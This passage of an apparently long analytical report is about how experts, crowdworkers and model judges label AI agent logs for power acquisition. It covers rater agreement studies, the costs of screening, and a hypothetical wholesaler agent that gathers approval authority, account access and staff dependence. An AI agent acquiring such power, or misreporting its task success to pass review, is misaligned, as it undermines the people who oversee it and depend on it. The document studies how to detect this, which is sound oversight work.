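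Krackhardt's method could also provide some of the missing ground truth. Suppose the wholesaler has four buyers and three people in finance, which makes 12 possible pairs of a buyer and a finance employee. Before the agent starts, everyone reports in a short survey whom they contact about approvals, and 7 of the pairs deal with each other directly. When they are surveyed again at the end of March, none of the pairs do, and everyone names the agent. The surveys would measure this change in who depends on whom, even if every message in the log looked harmless. Researchers could then test which raters had inferred the change from the log alone.

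The survey wouldn't show whether the change was excessive for the task. Staff may have stopped emailing each other because the agent was quicker, and could start again tomorrow if they still had the addresses and the authority. The survey should therefore also include a question about what would happen if the agent were switched off for a day. Even then, employees' own interests might bias their answers. A buyer who fears for her job might exaggerate the agent's influence, and a manager who chose the system might play it down. An outside specialist is more useful here because she can compare their accounts and check them against what the agent did.

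## Disagreement among experts and the cost of their labels

Specialists hired to judge agent logs are likely to disagree, even within one profession. Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from mental health, where psychiatrists rated chatbot replies. Like judges of agent logs, they had to decide from a written record whether an AI system had done harm or overstepped its role, though they weren't looking for gains in power.

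### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with symptoms of conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes. Each then independently rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote it.

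The researchers measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. They treated values below 0.40 as poor agreement.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Practical and encouraging next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 |
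| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries (being clear about the limits of an AI system) | 0.087 | −0.203 |

Agreement was poor on every factor and worst on harm and boundaries, the ones closest to what a rater of agent logs must judge.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some symptoms than others. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and by 0.57 on self-harm. They disagreed least about ADHD, at 0.46. The researchers are broadly right to emphasise that experts disagreed most where a mistake could be fatal, but the gap between suicide and ADHD was only 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

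In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might not. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot has no access to. This psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply included an explicit reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so 332 of the 360 received a 2 for boundaries. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

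The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views of good care, which more training or discussion would not reconcile. This is convincing for boundaries, because the third psychiatrist's stated rule accounts for nearly all of those scores. It is less certain for the other factors, because people can find principles to justify ratings they have already given. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would have been.

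The paper also describes its harm scales inconsistently. In one place 5 is the best score on every factor, and in another a higher score means more harm. The third psychiatrist's harm scores averaged above 4.7, so this person thought either that nearly every reply was about as dangerous as the scale allowed, or that the replies were safer than the other two psychiatrists thought. The second seems more likely, and it would contradict the researchers' description of one rater as strict about everything.

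Psychiatry may be an unusually hard case. When clinicians diagnosed the same patients in trials of the profession's diagnostic manual, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. The study also had no lay group, so it can't show whether experts disagree more or less than other people.

Experts can also agree almost perfectly. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked three engineers to compare 40 pairs of machine-written plans and programs for testing AI agents. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.923. The engineers had two hours of training and a rubric that settled many questions in advance. For example, if two plans were equally complete, the shorter one won if it was at least 50 lines shorter. Agreement was lowest, at 0.70, on whether a program followed its plan, which takes more interpretation.

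A developer could write a similar rubric for power gains, which would probably increase agreement among raters. But the raters would then be applying the developer's idea of a power gain, so if the rubric left out other people's dependence on the agent, all of the raters would too.

An agreement figure for one AI system may not carry over to another either. The psychiatrists disagreed more about boundaries in GPT-5's replies than in any other model's. A panel that agrees about one agent's logs could disagree about another's if the second agent behaves in ways the rubric didn't anticipate.

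### What the crowd saw

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compared experts with a crowd in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, using an existing set of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The 123 crowdworkers lived in the United States and came in roughly equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. The experts were trust and safety staff, who write a company's rules on acceptable content and oversee safety testing. One expert labelled each conversation, and a group of five others checked the label.

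| | Experts say unsafe | Experts say safe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority says unsafe | 20% | 4% |
| Crowd majority says safe | 30% | 46% |

Measured against the experts' labels, the crowd's majority vote had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 92%. The two groups disagreed about 119 conversations. Only the experts saw a problem in 105 of them, and only the crowd did in the other 14. In a test of power gains with an independent answer key, such a lopsided split would suggest that expertise brings raters' judgments closer to the correct answers.

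The experts' labels are themselves the "gold" standard here, so the split shows only that the experts were stricter. Part of their advantage was also familiarity with the company's policy. The two groups' labels correlated least on breaches of that policy, at 0.39, compared with 0.70 for political content and 0.66 for harmful content. Even a perceptive crowdworker will miss breaches if they don't know how the company interprets its policy. Raters of agent logs could face the same problem if "more access than the task needed" depends on an internal rule that only the company's engineers know.

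Wang and colleagues think the crowd had its own insight into conversations about gender and sexism, where its labels differed systematically from the experts'. They argue that a few specialists can't be expected to know how a remark affects people with different lives. This is plausible, and it resembles the case for asking the junior buyer at the furniture wholesaler about the agent there. But there were few conversations on each topic, and a weak correlation between the two groups' labels doesn't show which group was right.

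Majority voting also hid some of the crowdworkers' "unsafe" labels. Individual crowdworkers chose "unsafe" 33% of the time, but the majority did so for only 24% of conversations. In one conversation, a user asked an insulting question about Asian people's bodies, and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts labelled this unsafe because of bias. Of 104 crowdworkers, 70 called it safe, so the majority label was "safe", although the other 34 had not chosen it.

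### Error, thresholds and definitions

Two raters can disagree about a log because one made a mistake, because they set different thresholds for what counts as power acquisition, or because they define power differently. Each cause needs a different remedy.

An auditor who skims the wholesaler's log might miss the split payments but catch them on a second reading. Rereading the log or adding more readers can correct a random error like this.

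In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students independently read logs of agents that operate computers and judged whether each agent had completed its task. They were unanimous on 75% of 1,128 runs. Experienced researchers later re-examined 373 runs while choosing a set of difficult cases, and found that 18 had been labeled incorrectly. Rereading the logs can correct such mistakes because the raters agree on what success would look like.

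Experts may also disagree because they use different cut-offs. Like V-Dem's strict and lenient experts, two security engineers may rank the logs in the same order but flag different numbers of them. Hiring ten more engineers would not fix this, because the average cut-off would still depend on who was hired. The developer could instead show raters examples just above and below the intended cut-off, or collect graded scores and choose the cut-off afterwards. If the raters label enough of the same logs, a model like V-Dem's can estimate each rater's cut-off.

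Raters with different ideas of power would rank the logs in different orders. A lawyer might put the wholesaler's renewal clause first, while a specialist in organisations might put the approvals channel first. Neither has misread the logs, and both would probably give the same answers a week later. In this case, the developer should replace the single label with separate questions, such as whether the agent still has access, whether it can commit the company to anything, and whether staff could manage without it. Someone would still have to decide which of these count as power acquisition, but that decision would be visible.

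Agreement coefficients don't distinguish these causes well. A fixed difference in strictness can push alpha below zero even when raters don't rank replies in opposite orders. If one rater gave every reply a 4, another a 3 and the last a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, though none of them had ranked any reply above another. The psychiatrists' alpha for boundaries was below zero, which the researchers interpret as meaning that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But the intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive, so on the whole the psychiatrists' rankings weren't opposed. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where the first gave a 4, but also gave a 2 to 92% of all the replies.

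A developer can separate the three causes of disagreement fairly cheaply by mixing thirty logs that the raters have already labelled into each rater's new batch. Raters who contradict their earlier labels are making errors. If the raters are consistent, the developer can compare how they rank the logs. When raters rank the logs similarly but some flag more of them than others, this suggests that they have different thresholds. Lasting disagreement over particular types of gain suggests that they are using different definitions.

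### What the labels are for

Whether to average the raters' answers also depends on why the developer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose ratings train language models: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The right answer is whatever the designers would have said, so the designers can overrule a rater. Differences among raters are noise around that answer, and a majority vote suits this role well. The engineers who applied Zhou and colleagues' rubric worked largely this way.

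Raters who supply evidence tell the designers something they don't already know. If it is a fact, such as whether a password still opens a vault, a majority vote can be reasonable. Coyne defends majority voting with Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer if its members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But if the designers want to know what a community thinks, they need the spread of opinion. If 60% of staff object to an agent approving their expenses, recording only that "staff object" leaves out the 40% who don't.

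Raters with authority have some right to decide, because they represent the people whom the system affects. A vote may still be justified because it is fair, rather than because it is accurate. The raters don't need to agree, and removing those who disagree with the designers would defeat the purpose. Coyne thinks a group can have this kind of authority only if it is random or representative and the designers have agreed to be guided by it, so four hired specialists would not qualify.

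A label for power acquisition can involve all of these roles at once. Whether the agent's account still works is a question of fact. Whether the task required the account may depend on the company's own policy, which raters can only extend. A department's staff could reasonably claim a say in how much the department should have to depend on an agent. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into separate questions, each with its own raters and method of combining their answers.

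His scheme explains the problem with averaging the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries. If one gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2 because they disagree about what a chatbot must disclose, the average of 3 reflects a standard that neither holds. If the 2 had been a mistake, averaging would at least have moved the score closer to the truth.

The main difficulty is that people may disagree about whether a question is factual. An engineer may think that "did the task need this permission?" has a factual answer, and that anyone could find it by running the task without the permission. A manager may reply that the task would have taken three times as long, and that the company had chosen speed. Someone has to decide what kind of question it is before choosing raters, and Coyne's categories alone aren't enough to decide it.

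He also warns about developers who claim to rely on independent raters while controlling the answers. A company could hire security experts, drop those who often disagree with its own staff, and then announce that experts found little power-seeking in its agents. The experts would appear to share responsibility for a judgement that was largely the company's.

### Combining four specialists

Coyne calls it self-defeating to choose raters because they notice different harms and then average their answers. A developer would do this by hiring a security engineer, a lawyer, an auditor and a specialist in organisations, then taking a majority vote.

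To see the size of the effect, suppose that specialists work independently and that each one catches 80% of the gains in their own field, catches 10% of those outside it, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless logs. These rates are invented.

| Type of log | Panel flags it if at least three do | Panel flags it if anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that all four can see (80% each) | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Gain in only one specialist's field | 2% | 85% |
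| Harmless log | 0.05% | 19% |

A majority vote works well for gains that everyone can see, but for a gain in one field it discards nearly everything the relevant specialist found, because the other three voters usually outvote them. Condorcet's theorem doesn't support majority voting here, since three of the four voters are more likely to be wrong than right. Requiring only two flags would still catch just 22% of these gains.

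The any-flag rule keeps the specialist's finding but also everyone's false alarms. In 1,000 logs with 14 gains, each in only one specialist's field, the rule would catch about 12 gains and raise 183 false alarms, compared with 49 for one specialist working alone. The majority rule would raise hardly any false alarms but would most likely catch no gains. In practice, specialists would probably wrongly flag some of the same odd-looking logs, which would reduce the 183.

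Discussion can keep the gains and remove some of the false alarms. When the three annotators used by Sun and colleagues disagreed about a run, two senior reviewers discussed it and reached a decision together instead of counting votes. Every annotator had to write down a reason for the label, which gave the reviewers something concrete to discuss. A quarter of the runs went through this process, and the reviewers discarded runs with remaining quality problems instead of forcing a label.

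The specialist panel could similarly discuss every log that anyone had flagged, about 195 in the example. At 15 minutes per log for four people, this would take 195 hours of their combined time. If the panel kept nine in ten of the real gains and rejected four in five of the false alarms, it would be left with about 11 gains and 37 false alarms. But if the others persuaded the lone specialist to drop half the real gains, only 6 would remain.

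The developer should therefore not let the panel drop a flag just because most members disagree with it. If the organisation specialist writes that finance can no longer check an invoice without the agent, the other three should have to name an employee who can, not just say that the case looks routine. The panel could also pass unresolved flags to the developer with both sides' reasons.

Discussion can't catch a power gain that nobody flagged. In Sun and colleagues' procedure, a unanimous verdict was normally final, so a mistake shared by all three annotators would usually have gone uncorrected.

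### Hours per log

Expert labels take a long time. Zhou and colleagues' engineers spent an average of 68 minutes on each case, so three of them needed about 136 hours in total for 40 cases. Each case included an agent's source code, records of its runs, and two evaluation plans with their programs. Checking one log for power gains could be quicker, although a month-long log like the wholesaler's could easily take longer.

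Sun and colleagues report about 800 hours of human work for their 1,128 runs, or 43 minutes per run. This includes three readings of each run, the senior reviews and the later rechecking, so a single reading took at most about 14 minutes on average. Their annotators judged whether the agent had completed its task. Tracing what an agent could do with its new permissions would probably take longer, because the answer may not be on the screen.

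The example below applies such figures to 1,000 logs. It uses the base rate from the *SysAdmin* test, 40 gains in 2,800 logs, which gives about 14 gains. The other assumptions are:

- An expert spends 68 minutes on a log, earns $100 an hour and catches 80% of the gains.
- A lay rater spends 10 minutes on a log, earns $15 an hour, catches 30% of the gains and correctly passes 90% of the harmless logs.

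The 68-minute figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose task was different and probably more demanding. The pay rates, the lay raters' 10 minutes and all the detection rates are round numbers chosen for the example, not measurements.

If experts read everything, they work for 1,133 hours, cost about $113,000 and find about 11 of the 14 gains.

The cheaper plan is to have a lay rater screen every log and send only the flagged ones to an expert. The screening costs $2,500, and the rater flags about 4 logs with real gains and 99 harmless ones. Experts charge about $11,700 to read those 103, for a total of about $14,000, and they confirm 3 or 4 gains.

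Experts can't recover a gain that the screen has dropped, because they never see the log. The share of gains found at the end is

lay sensitivity × expert sensitivity = 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

This assumes that experts do as well on the gains that pass the screen as on the rest. Experts may do better on those gains, which may be easier, but even perfect experts couldn't raise the total above 30%. With these experts, the lay raters would have to catch at least 63% of the gains for the whole process to find half.

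Screening costs about $4,100 per gain found, compared with $9,900 for experts alone, but it misses eight more gains. Finding those eight would cost another $99,000, or about $12,400 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm a missed gain could cause, which will differ greatly between an agent that sorts holiday photographs and one that controls payments.

### Cheaper and dearer mixtures

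The same assumptions give a rough price for some other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cost | Gains found, of about 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read every log | $113,000 | 11 |
| One lay rater screens each log, experts read the flagged ones | $14,000 | 3 or 4 |
| Experts read 125 logs chosen at random | $14,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Three lay raters screen each log, experts read any log that one of them flags | $39,000 | 7 or 8 |

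Lay screening is clearly better than spending the same small budget on having experts read randomly chosen logs. Adding two more lay raters also looks like good value, because it doubles the number of gains found for about a third of the cost of using experts alone.

That result depends on the three lay raters missing different gains. If they all overlook the same 70% because none of them knows what a service account can do, the extra raters raise more false alarms without finding more gains. The developer would pay almost as much and still find only 3 or 4. Before hiring more lay raters, it would make sense to test a few on planted gains to see whether they catch different ones.

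The figure of 11 for experts alone also assumes that every gain falls within the expert's field. Suppose instead that the gains are spread evenly over four fields and that each specialist has the rates from the panel example, 80% in their own field and 10% elsewhere. A security engineer who read all 1,000 logs would find only about 4 gains, still for $113,000. If all four specialists read every log, they would find about 12 gains, but this would cost $453,000, not counting any discussion among them. If all four read only the logs that a lay rater had flagged, the total cost would be about $49,000, but they would find at most 4 gains because the lay rater would have missed the rest.

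Choosing the right specialist for each log could therefore save more money than negotiating their pay. A log that contains a new contract could go to a lawyer, and one with changed permissions to a security engineer. This would work less well for indirect gains that cross fields, since a log may go to a specialist in one field when the clue that matters is in another.

A developer might also replace the lay screen with a model judge, which would read all the logs for much less money. The model's sensitivity, in place of the lay raters', would then limit what experts could find. Sun and colleagues tested how well 27 models reproduced their human labels for task success. The best looked adequate on the full set, but on the difficult set, drawn mostly from runs that had divided the human annotators, the best model was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%. Models tended to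 label failed runs as successes when the agent claimed to have finished. If this tendency carried over to power gains, a model might accept an agent's explanation that it needed a new permission.

It is expensive to have experts check a random sample of the logs that a screen didn't flag. In the example with one lay rater, having experts read 100 of the 897 unflagged logs would cost about $11,000, nearly doubling the budget. They would find at least one gain about 60% of the time. Even one find would suggest that there were roughly nine gains among the unflagged logs, more than twice as many as the screen had caught.
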